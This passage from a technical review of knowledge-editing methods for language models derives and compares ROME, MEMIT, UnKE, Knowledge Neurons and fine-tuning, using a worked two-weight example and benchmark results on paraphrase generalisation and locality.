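$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

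The numerator is the residual, the difference between the wanted value and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so the layer returns exactly $v_*$. The whole change is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

For any other key $q$, the layer's output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} q}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit therefore changes the output for every key by a multiple of the same residual. Under plain gradient descent, the effect on $q$ depended on the overlap $k^{\top}q$. Here it depends on $k^{\top}C^{-1}q$, where $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to the directions that stored keys use heavily. If the keys for Gazi University and AnadoluJet overlap mainly in those directions, the output for AnadoluJet changes little.

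The formula works only if $k_*$ is the same vector everywhere it appears. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare edit prompt in others. Some edits then disabled the model. The algebra suggests this can happen because two different keys can bring the denominator close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. With one key throughout, the denominator is always positive. Using one key everywhere stopped edits from disabling the model.

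That correction exposed a second problem. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examined the facts that had caused the original code to break the model. For these facts, the averaged key differs so much from the bare prompt's key that a corrected edit often failed on its own edit prompt. Putting one of the random passages used during editing before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100 per cent in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The new fact was therefore in the weights, but the bare prompt's key did not retrieve it. Even with the passage in front, edits to these facts succeeded on only 17 per cent of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, compared with 42 per cent for other facts.

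### What the formula assumes

Nobody can check whether pre-training left $W$ at a least-squares optimum, but the formula does not really depend on this. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) and *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) describe ROME as solving a slightly different problem:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lVert \hat W K - W K\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

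The aim is now to preserve whatever the layer currently returns for the old keys. $W$ fits those outputs exactly by definition, so the same derivation still works, but it no longer shows that the current outputs are the stored facts.

The assumption about the keys is harder to avoid. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. Only the relative sizes of the entries in $C$ matter, because any constant factor cancels. The sample includes every kind of token, not just the last tokens of subjects, so common words strongly influence which outputs the update preserves. If few keys in the sample use some direction, the formula penalizes changes along it only lightly, even if an important fact depends on it. The objective also sums errors over all the keys, so the total can be small even when the error for one neighbour is large.

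### Many facts at once

ROME's constraint covers only one fact. MEMIT handles a whole batch by dropping the exact constraint and adding the new pairs to the least-squares problem. Let $K_1$ hold the keys for the new facts and $M_1$ the values wanted for them, and let $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old pairs. MEMIT minimises

$$\lVert \hat W K_0 - M_0\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W K_1 - M_1\rVert^2$$

Write the new matrix as $W_0 + \Delta$, where $W_0$ is the old one. The normal equation for all the pairs together is

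$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = M_0K_0^{\top} + M_1K_1^{\top}$$

As before, $W_0K_0K_0^{\top} = M_0K_0^{\top}$, so these terms cancel and leave

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = (M_1 - W_0K_1)K_1^{\top}$$

If $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ is the matrix of residuals and $C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

In this formula the scale of $C_0$ does matter, because it determines how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues set $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$, where the average again comes from a sample of Wikipedia text and $\lambda$ acts as the number of old memories. They use a $\lambda$ of 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. In their tests, locality and fluency improved steadily as $\lambda$ increased, but efficacy and paraphrase generalisation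 fell. The combined score was highest at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000.

The case of a single fact shows how MEMIT relates to ROME. With one key $k$ and one residual $r$, the update becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^{\top}}{1 + k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k}$$

This is ROME's update with an extra 1 in the denominator. MEMIT therefore writes only a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the residual, where $s = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$, while ROME writes all of it. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, $s$ grows and the two updates converge.

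With $\lambda$ at 15,000, one layer of GPT-J would write only about half the residual for a typical key. Averaged over the keys in the text sample, $k^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]^{-1}k$ equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J, so $s$ is about 1.1. The keys of subjects may not be typical, but this fits Meng and colleagues' finding that, with small batches, ROME generalised better to paraphrases and had slightly worse locality. They attribute the better generalisation to ROME's exact constraint.

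*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* tested whether the constraint makes much difference when facts are edited in batches. It introduced EMMET, which requires the layer to return every new value exactly, and found that EMMET performs about as well as MEMIT. Whether the fit is exact or approximate therefore seems to matter less than what the two methods share.

Neither version handles two edits to the same subject well. Edits to the headquarters and the founding year of Gazi University, for example, share the same averaged key but need different values. No exact solution exists, so least squares returns a compromise between the two values. CounterFact barely tests this case because nearly every record has its own subject.

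### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME edits one layer, but MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. Meng and colleagues chose these ranges with causal tracing. They spread the edit across several layers because earlier work by Zhu and colleagues suggested that small weight changes do less damage.

MEMIT first looks for a new hidden state for each fact $i$ at the top layer of the range, $L$, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. It adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the residual stream after this layer, at the subject's last token, and adjusts $\delta_i$ by gradient descent until the target answer becomes likely, again averaging over random passages. In GPT-J, it also limits the length of $\delta_i$ to three quarters of the length of the original hidden state $h_i^{L}$. The target hidden state is then $z_i = h_i^{L} + \delta_i$.

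It then works upwards through the layers. At layer $l$, it computes the keys and asks the MLP to add

$$r_i^{l} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

to its output for each fact. In GPT-J, layer 3 receives a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 receives everything that is left. Every change affects the layers above it, so MEMIT runs the model again after each one to get new keys and a new $h_i^{L}$. This also lets higher layers make up part of what lower layers failed to write.

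Meng and colleagues got better efficacy, generalisation and locality when they spread the edit over more layers. Editing MLPs near the top of the model worked considerably worse, as did editing attention weights instead of MLPs.

MEMIT computes its weight changes with a formula, but most of its running time is spent finding the target vectors by gradient descent. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, finding the vectors took about 6.5 hours and computing the weight changes took 0.9 hours. Fine-tuning one layer on the same facts took 29 minutes. The MEMIT code searched for the vectors one after another, but the searches are independent, so running them in parallel could avoid much of MEMIT's running time.

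### Separating the objective from the solver

Two other methods combine an objective and a solver differently from fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT.

UnKE, by Deng and colleagues, specifies what a layer should return but reaches it by gradient descent on the weights. They designed it for long free-text answers. Like MEMIT, it first searches for a hidden state that makes the answer likely, although it does this at the last token of the question, usually after layer 7. It then trains all the weights of that layer, including attention, to produce this state. The loss is a sum of squared distances with three parts:

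- the distance between the layer's output at the question's last token and the wanted state;
- the change in its output at the earlier tokens of the question;
- the change in its output on a sample of ordinary text.

The last part serves the same purpose as $C_0$ in MEMIT. A closed-form solution is not feasible here, as Jiang and colleagues note, because the output of a whole layer, unlike that of $W_{proj}$, is not a linear function of its weights.

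On KEBench, a set of questions about fact triples, UnKE gave the new answer to 94.3 per cent of the edited questions and 86.4 per cent of paraphrases, compared with ROME's 77.9 and 68.4 per cent. UnKE was worse at preserving unrelated facts about the edited subject, with an accuracy of 90.4 per cent against ROME's 96.8 per cent. UnKE also changes more weights and writes at a different token, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the solver. FT-L, which also trains weights by gradient descent, succeeded on only 14.7 per cent of the edited questions. Since UnKE uses gradient descent on the weights too, that cannot by itself explain FT-L's low score.

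Deng and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which mattered. With long answers, the full method's output had a similarity of 99.6 out of 100 to the target text. Removing the part that protects the earlier tokens of the question reduced similarity to 21.2, while removing the part that protects ordinary text barely affected it. A likely explanation is that the search for the hidden state assumes the rest of the question stays unchanged, so the state it finds no longer produces the answer once training has altered the other tokens.

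*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) skips the search for a value. It uses Geva and colleagues' view of the memory, in which each entry of the key has its own value vector. Dai and colleagues find the entries that matter for a fact by raising each one from zero to its normal size in 20 steps and adding up the gradients of the correct answer's probability. They keep the entries that score highly across many wordings of the fact, about four on average in BERT. For an edit, they also leave out entries shared by many facts with the same relation.

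They then change the value vector $v_i$ of each remaining entry directly:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - e_{old} + 8\,e_{new}$$

Here $e_{old}$ and $e_{new}$ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. There is no loss to minimise at this stage, and the factor of 8 is a fixed setting.

The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, and the old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5 per cent. Changing the same number of random entries never produced the new answer. Dai and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Katz and colleagues' shortcut also adds the answer's embedding without a search, and it almost always worked on the edit prompt, but it used the whole key instead of a few entries. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that four entries are often too few to make an edit work.

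| Method | What the new weights should achieve | How the weights change | What gradients of the answer's probability are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | a high probability for the new answer | gradient descent | changing the weights |
| ROME and MEMIT | a wanted value for the subject's key | formula | finding the value |
| UnKE | a wanted hidden state at the question's last token | gradient descent | finding the hidden state |
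| Knowledge Neurons | more of the new answer's embedding in the layer's output, and less of the old one's | addition of fixed multiples of the embeddings | selecting the neurons |

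## The same edit solved both ways on a small matrix

When Meng and colleagues compare FT with ROME, several things differ at once, including the layer and the tokens whose keys the edit writes to. To see what the solver contributes, both methods have to start from the same key $k$ and the same wanted value $v$. They then need a weight change that satisfies

$$\Delta W\,k = r, \qquad r = v - Wk$$

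Many changes satisfy this equation.

This invented example compares the weight changes that the two methods make. The layer takes a key with two entries and returns a single number, which means "Ankara" if it is positive and "Glasgow" if it is negative. The weights are $W = (1/3,\ 0)$. Gazi University has the key $(3, 1)$, and its neighbour AnadoluJet has the key $(3, -1)$. The first entry represents what the two Turkish organisations have in common, and the second represents what distinguishes them. The layer returns 1 for both. After the edit, it should return −1 for Gazi University, so $r = -2$, and still return 1 for AnadoluJet.

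### The smallest change to the weights

Suppose plain gradient descent minimises the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert v - Wk\rVert^2$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\eta\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

This is the delta rule, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes as an improved way to update a key-value memory. With $\eta = 0.05$, the first step changes $W$ by $(-0.3, -0.1)$ and takes the output for Gazi University from 1 to 0. Each later step halves the remaining error, so the output goes to −0.5, then −0.75, and approaches −1. Every step is a multiple of $k$, so the total change is too, and only one multiple gives the right output:

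$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^2} = \frac{-2\,(3,\ 1)}{10} = (-0.6,\ -0.2)$$

This is also the smallest change that works. Any other solution equals this one plus some $E$ with $Ek = 0$. The rows of $E$ are at right angles to $k$, so adding $E$ can only make the change larger. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) states more generally that if gradient descent with very small steps reaches an exact fit in a linear regression with more unknowns than equations, that fit is the one closest to the starting point.

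The output for AnadoluJet changes by $-0.6 \times 3 + 0.2 = -1.6$, from 1 to −0.6, so the layer now returns "Glasgow" for AnadoluJet as well. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching entry of the key, so most of the change falls on the first weight, which affects the output for both organisations.

### The smallest change to the outputs

ROME's formula minimises a different quantity. *CoRect* (2026) writes the problem as

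$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W q\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta W k = r$$

where the average runs over typical keys $q$. If the two organisations' keys are the typical ones, the average of $qq^{\top}$ is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Changing the first weight therefore adds nine times as much to the average squared disturbance as changing the second by the same amount.

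The earlier derivation of ROME used a Lagrange multiplier, but rescaling the keys leads to the same formula and makes the comparison with gradient descent clearer. Let $k' = C^{-1/2}k$ and $\Delta W' = \Delta W C^{1/2}$. The constraint becomes $\Delta W' k' = r$, and the disturbance becomes $\lVert \Delta W'\rVert^2$. This is the smallest-change problem again, with rescaled keys, so its solution is $r\,k'^{\top}/\lVert k'\rVert^2$. In the original coordinates that is

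$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k} = \frac{-2\,(1/3,\ 1)}{2} = (-1/3,\ -1)$$

The output for Gazi University becomes −1, as required. For AnadoluJet the two parts of the change cancel ($-1 + 1 = 0$), so the output stays at 1. The average squared disturbance over the two keys is 2, compared with 3.28 for the gradient solution. It cannot be lower than 2, because the output for Gazi University has to change by 2.

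The rescaling is called whitening. Here it divides the first entry of each key by three, which turns the keys into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The angle between them grows from 37 to 90 degrees, so an edit to one no longer affects the other.

This complete protection is partly an artefact of the example. When $C$ comes from exactly as many independent keys as each key has entries, whitening always puts those keys at right angles. A real layer handles far more keys than that. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the angles between the keys of 128 subjects in the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most angles were close to 90 degrees after whitening, but not before.

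Some pairs of subjects still overlap almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, an edit to Vladimir Mayakovsky would change the output for Vladimir Bukovsky by the full residual. Hu and colleagues report that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it Bukovsky's. They found the same overlap between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

### A small weight change can do more damage

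The closed-form change has length 1.05, and the gradient change has length 0.63. Although the closed-form change is larger, it does not affect AnadoluJet, while the gradient change gives AnadoluJet the wrong answer.

This bears on capped fine-tuning, which Zhu and colleagues based on the idea that small weight changes do little damage. That is true for small enough changes, but it does not show which of two changes does less damage. A limit on length gives only an upper bound on the disturbance:

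$$\lVert \Delta W q\rVert \le \lVert \Delta W\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert$$

For AnadoluJet, the gradient solution causes a disturbance of 1.6, against a bound of 2.0, and the closed form causes a disturbance of 0, against a bound of 3.3. The gradient solution comes close to its bound because its change is in nearly the same direction as AnadoluJet's key.

A limit on how much each weight may change can rule out the better edit. A limit of 0.6, for example, allows the gradient solution but excludes the closed-form solution, which changes the second weight by 1.

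### What happens to a paraphrase

Now suppose that rewording the question changes the key at "University" to $(3, 0)$, which removes the feature that distinguishes Gazi University from AnadoluJet. The table compares the results. Its last row uses the closed form with 4 instead of 9 in $C$.

| Edit | Weight change | Gazi University | AnadoluJet | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
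| gradient descent | (−0.60, −0.20) | −1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| closed form | (−0.33, −1.00) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| closed form, with 4 in place of 9 | (−0.46, −0.62) | −1 | 0.23 | −0.38 |

Gradient descent gives the right answer, "Glasgow", to the paraphrase. The closed form gives 0, which favours neither city, because keeping the edit local also stops it from generalising.

A better solver could not avoid this trade-off, because the paraphrase's key is halfway between the other two keys and any matrix maps it to the average of their outputs. If Gazi University gives −1 and AnadoluJet stays at exactly 1, the paraphrase has to give 0. With Gazi University at −1, the paraphrase can get the right sign only if AnadoluJet's output falls a little. In the last row of the table it does, and all three answers have the right sign. CounterFact's tests would count that edit as a complete success, so preserving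 old outputs as closely as possible need not give the best score.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured how much of an edit reaches a reworded subject in Llama 2 7B, using the overlap between whitened keys, scaled so that the original key scores 1. On this scale, the paraphrase in the example would score 0.5 and AnadoluJet 0. When they reworded the subject's name, for instance from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the score generally fell below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key, and ROME's success rate fell from 100 to 61 per cent. CounterFact's paraphrases never change the subject's name.

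### The measure of size matters more than the solver

Each of these solutions can come from either a formula or an iterative method. The expression $rk^{\top}/\lVert k\rVert^2$ gives the result of gradient descent without taking any steps. In the other direction, Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, analyse gradient descent that multiplies every gradient by a fixed matrix $P$. For a single key, their result says that it converges to

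$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{k^{\top}Pk}$$

With $P = C^{-1}$, this is exactly ROME's update, so gradient descent with its steps rescaled by $C^{-1}$ would protect AnadoluJet as well as the formula does.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) combined the two methods to edit image generators. Their layers included nonlinear steps, so no formula gave the whole answer. They fixed the direction $C^{-1}k$, which depends only on the key and the statistics, and used an optimiser to find how far to move each row of the matrix along it. In the small example, the optimiser would have only one number to find.

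Neither measure of size is better for every purpose. Vaswani and colleagues looked for a measure that would beat ordinary length when a model learns a linear rule from a few noiseless examples. In the error bound they studied, no choice was better in every case, even with full knowledge of $C$. $C$ is better suited to editing, because the matrix already gives the right outputs for most keys and the aim is to keep them.

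### Writing only half the residual

For a single fact, MEMIT writes the fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the residual, where $s = k^{\top}C^{-1}k/\lambda$ and $\lambda$ acts as the number of old memories. In the example, $k^{\top}C^{-1}k = 2$, so setting $\lambda = 2$ gives $s = 1$, and MEMIT writes half the residual. The weights change by $(-1/6,\ -1/2)$. The output for Gazi University stops at 0, AnadoluJet stays at 1, and the paraphrase reaches only 0.5, which still means "Ankara".

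The two old memories are the keys of Gazi University and AnadoluJet, each with the value 1. The edit moves the output only halfway because the layer now has to fit Gazi University's key to both 1 and −1, and the least-squares solution is the midpoint. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the old value less weight, so at $\lambda = 0.2$ the output reaches −0.82.

### What the example leaves out

The example has only one token position, so it leaves out any damage that fine-tuning does through shared words such as "in". This probably makes fine-tuning look more local than it is.

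Most fine-tuning editors use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved that if there is an exact solution in which every weight changes by the same amount, in the direction that the first gradient step would take it, Adam converges to that solution. Here that solution is $(-0.5, -0.5)$, which puts AnadoluJet at 0 and the paraphrase at −0.5. Adam damages the neighbour less than plain gradient descent does in this example, but this does not always hold. Wilson and colleagues also constructed a classification problem in which plain gradient descent makes no errors on new cases, while a close relative of Adam gives every new case the same label.

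The squared error also gives both methods a fixed target of −1, whereas FT continues until "Glasgow" has a probability of about 97 per cent. If the layer's output is the log odds of "Ankara" against "Glasgow", that probability corresponds to an output of about −3.5. With that target, gradient descent would take AnadoluJet to −2.6, which gives "Glasgow" a probability of 93 per cent. The closed form would still leave AnadoluJet at 1, but it would move the paraphrase to −1.2, which gives the new answer. A more extreme target can recover some of the generalisation that the closed form loses. In the theory of Yan and colleagues, too, the new value has to be larger when a reworded subject's key is less like the edited key. They warn that large updates can damage the model.

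In a transformer, many later layers process the edited layer's output before it becomes an answer, so a large change in one direction may make no difference to the answer, while a small change in another reverses it. The closed form does not account for this. *Moir* (2026) shows that giving more weight to the output directions that matter most would not change the update in MEMIT and a related method, because the weighting cancels out of the solution and leaves an update that depends on statistics of the keys alone.

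Those statistics can be wrong, whereas the example uses exactly the keys that the edit should protect. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) points out that inverting $C$ requires about as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues sampled 100,000 keys, which is more than enough, but an invertible $C$ can still misrepresent the subjects close to the edited one. If the sampled keys in the example had used both entries equally and independently, $C$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix. The closed form would then give the same weight change as gradient descent, and the edit would change the answer for AnadoluJet to Glasgow.

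## Tests of single edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects

In the two-weight example, the closed form kept the neighbour's answer, but the edit did not carry over to the paraphrase. Meng and colleagues found that ROME does well on both in real models. They made one edit at a time, using 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the alternative.

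| Model | Editor | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | none | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | FT | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

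Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one on a quarter of the paraphrases. FT-L's score of 48.7 per cent therefore means that it changed the result on only about a third of the rest.

### More paraphrases, fewer neighbours

FT-L is weaker on paraphrases, and FT is weaker on neighbourhood prompts. In GPT-2 XL, FT scores 39 points higher than FT-L on paraphrases and 30 points lower on neighbourhood prompts. In GPT-J, it scores 49 points higher and 68 points lower. Without the cap, fine-tuning can make a larger change, which affects both reworded questions and other subjects because nothing in the loss separates the two. The GPT-J result also reflects the choice of layer, because FT and FT-L change layers that are far apart in that model.

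ROME avoids this trade-off in both models, as the closed form did in the small example once the target value was more extreme. CounterFact's paraphrases also help ROME because they keep the subject's exact name.

ROME outperforms FT mainly on neighbours, and FT-L almost entirely on paraphrases. In GPT-J, ROME's and FT-L's neighbourhood scores differ by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Testing two settings also gives little evidence of how well fine-tuning could do at its best. Meng and colleagues chose FT-L's cap from three candidates, using 50 records and at most 25 optimisation steps.

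The size of the probability gap reveals differences that the success rates don't show. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the edit prompt and 63 on paraphrases. The lead fell from 99 to 47 points for FT and from 92 to 29 for FT-L. FT's errors on neighbouring subjects in GPT-J were also large, with the new answer leading by an average of 51 points.

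KE and MEND, the editors that learn to transform a gradient, did worse on neighbouring subjects than FT in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues then retrained both on CounterFact. MEND's paraphrase score rose from 65.4 to 97.0 per cent, and its neighbourhood score fell from 37.9 to 5.5. KE's scores moved in the same directions. One would expect this from training that rewards success on paraphrases and protects only randomly chosen inputs.

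### What the edited models write

Meng and colleagues also generated text with the edited models. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the text from GPT-2 XL edited with ROME had Curie collaborating with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and credited him with the first vaccine. In the text from the model edited with FT, his collaborator was Louis Pasteur. With FT-L, Curie helped to develop vaccines in the text from one prompt but discovered radium in the text from another.

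ROME's version still described Robert Millikan as an astronomer, but it may have had an easier test than the other editors. Their texts about Millikan begin with the same wording as the edit, whereas ROME's begins "Robert Millikan works in the field of".

After some edits, the model's text combined the new fact with related knowledge. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, ROME's version generated text that put Loch Lomond nearby, and FT's version mentioned the Scottish Highlands. Other edits produced less consistent text. When they edited GPT-J to make Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, ROME's version generated text in which his parents came from Frankfurt but he was "born and raised in Hanover". FT's version just repeated "Frankfurt".

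Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME, FT-L and the unedited GPT-2 XL for 50 invented facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than FT-L's, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The two methods had scored almost the same on the automatic fluency measure, which detects repetition.

One of the invented facts made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana. When asked what language people speak in Tirana's twin city, the model edited with ROME produced something like a news report about the Chinese economy. All three raters found this text the most consistent and FT-L's the most fluent. The volunteers saw no text from FT, so their ratings compare ROME only with FT-L, the fine-tuning method that generalised less well.

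### Editing attention instead

If middle-layer MLPs recall a fact and later attention layers only read it out, an edit to attention should change what the model writes after one prompt without changing the stored fact. Meng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the attention weights in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where they had found the strongest attention effect by causal tracing. They capped each weight's change at 0.001 and trained the model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

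The model's completion of the edit prompt placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answer to "What is the Eiffel Tower?" described the tower as a symbol of France, and it completed "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with "the Eiffel Tower". The model edited with ROME generated text that described the tower as the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica.

Meng and colleagues take this as support for their account of where facts are stored. However, the attention edit used capped fine-tuning, while the MLP edit used ROME's formula. Capped fine-tuning fails on about half of the paraphrases even when it edits MLP weights, so the attention edit's failure may have little to do with attention. Applying the same method to both sets of weights would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the location.

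### Unrelated questions miss most of the damage

On zsRE, the differences in locality almost disappear. Meng and colleagues tested 10,000 records on GPT-2 XL, which answered 24.2 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly before editing. It scored 23.2 per cent after FT, 23.4 after FT-L and 24.2 after ROME. FT nearly halved the neighbourhood score on CounterFact but lowered this score by only one point. It also had little room to fall, because the model got about three quarters of the questions wrong before editing.

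CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are better at finding damage, but their scoring compares only two answers. *HiEdit* (2026) still scores CounterFact this way, and *Moir* reports the comparison alongside a stricter score that checks whether each token of the answer is the model's top prediction.

### Mentioning the edited subject first

A neighbourhood prompt normally doesn't mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the new fact in front of each prompt and used the resulting test, CounterFact+, on single edits. After an edit to the actress Danielle Darrieux, for example, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

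| Model | Editor | Neighbourhood prompts right (%) | With the new fact in front (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | none | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The ranking reverses, with FT-L now preserving neighbouring facts better than ROME and MEMIT in both models. The unedited models also do worse, probably because they tend to repeat a word that has just appeared, but this cannot explain ROME's much larger drop.

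A possible reason is that ROME's formula protects the layer's output for other subjects' keys but replaces it for the edited subject's key. When Darrieux's name appears in the text, the layer produces the new value there, and later attention layers can pick it up even when the question is about Montesquieu. No choice of the matrix $C$ would prevent this. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give an example from a smaller GPT-2 model edited with ROME to place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

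Part of FT-L's lead may come from its weaker edits. It changes the answer on fewer than half of the paraphrases, so the new answer has less influence when the subject appears in a different context. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' result shows that ROME's high neighbourhood score depends on the two subjects appearing separately, which they often don't in ordinary text. It does not show that fine-tuning in general is more local, because they did not test FT, which generalises better.

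### Letting the model write its own answer

Scores can also be too high because the test gives the model part of the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Yang, Sun and colleagues, examines a common practice called teacher forcing. If the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target is "Horacio Coppola", the tester supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts "Coppola", even if the model would have started with a different name. Many tests also cut the output off at the target's length and give partial credit for each correct token.

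Yang and colleagues compared this with a more realistic test. They put an instruction to answer before each question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the result. They used zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. Their fine-tuning method was FT-M, which trains one layer on the whole target answer, and their version of ROME included the correction to its keys. The table gives their scores for single edits on the realistic test, in per cent.

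| Dataset | Model | Edited question: FT-M | Edited question: ROME | Paraphrase: FT-M | Paraphrase: ROME | Locality: FT-M | Locality: ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Llama 2 7B | 56.2 | 74.1 | 47.0 | 65.6 | 87.5 | 94.6 |
| zsRE | Mistral 7B | 44.1 | 60.8 | 35.8 | 57.3 | 93.7 | 83.9 |
| zsRE | Llama 3 8B | 70.6 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 59.7 | 92.3 |
| CounterFact | Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 83.6 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 93.9 |
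| CounterFact | Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 86.6 | 22.0 | 48.8 | 76.0 | 90.8 |
| CounterFact | Llama 3 8B | 91.6 | 87.7 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 13.8 | 84.5 |
| QAEdit | Llama 2 7B | 61.1 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 41.1 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| QAEdit | Mistral 7B | 56.2 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 43.5 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| QAEdit | Llama 3 8B | 56.0 | 69.1 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 92.0 |

ROME no longer leads consistently on paraphrases. FT-M does better in five of the nine comparisons, including all three on QAEdit. But ROME leads on locality in eight of nine, so fine-tuning still does damage under realistic conditions. ROME's locality leads are largest on CounterFact, which was built to detect that damage.

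ROME's paraphrase scores on CounterFact are 42 to 49 per cent here, compared with 96 per cent or more in the 2022 study. The models and the criteria for success both differ. In 2022 an edit only had to make the new answer more probable than the old one, whereas here the model has to write the new answer.

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time to see which mattered most, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. With the instruction in front, removing teacher forcing lowered FT-M's score from 93.7 to 80.0 per cent and ROME's from 93.0 to 85.1. Replacing partial credit with a judge lowered FT-M's score by another 5 points and ROME's by 7. Letting the model end its own answers then lowered the scores to 52.8 for FT-M and 55.6 for ROME.

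Stopping was an even bigger problem without the instruction, when FT-M fell from 100 to 20.2 per cent and ROME from 95.4 to 47.8. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. The judge's instructions treat a repeated answer as wrong, so some of the lost points come from text after a correct answer. That text matters to a user, but it doesn't mean the edit failed to store the fact.

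Teacher forcing is also a poor explanation for CounterFact's high scores. Most of the dataset's target answers are a single token, so teacher forcing usually has no earlier answer tokens to supply to the model.

### Whole articles and negated questions

The ranking is less clear for longer texts. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues asked edited models to write two articles, one about the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and one about something closely related, such as the park beside it. They trained a model to rate the articles on a seven-point scale and applied it to 300 edits.

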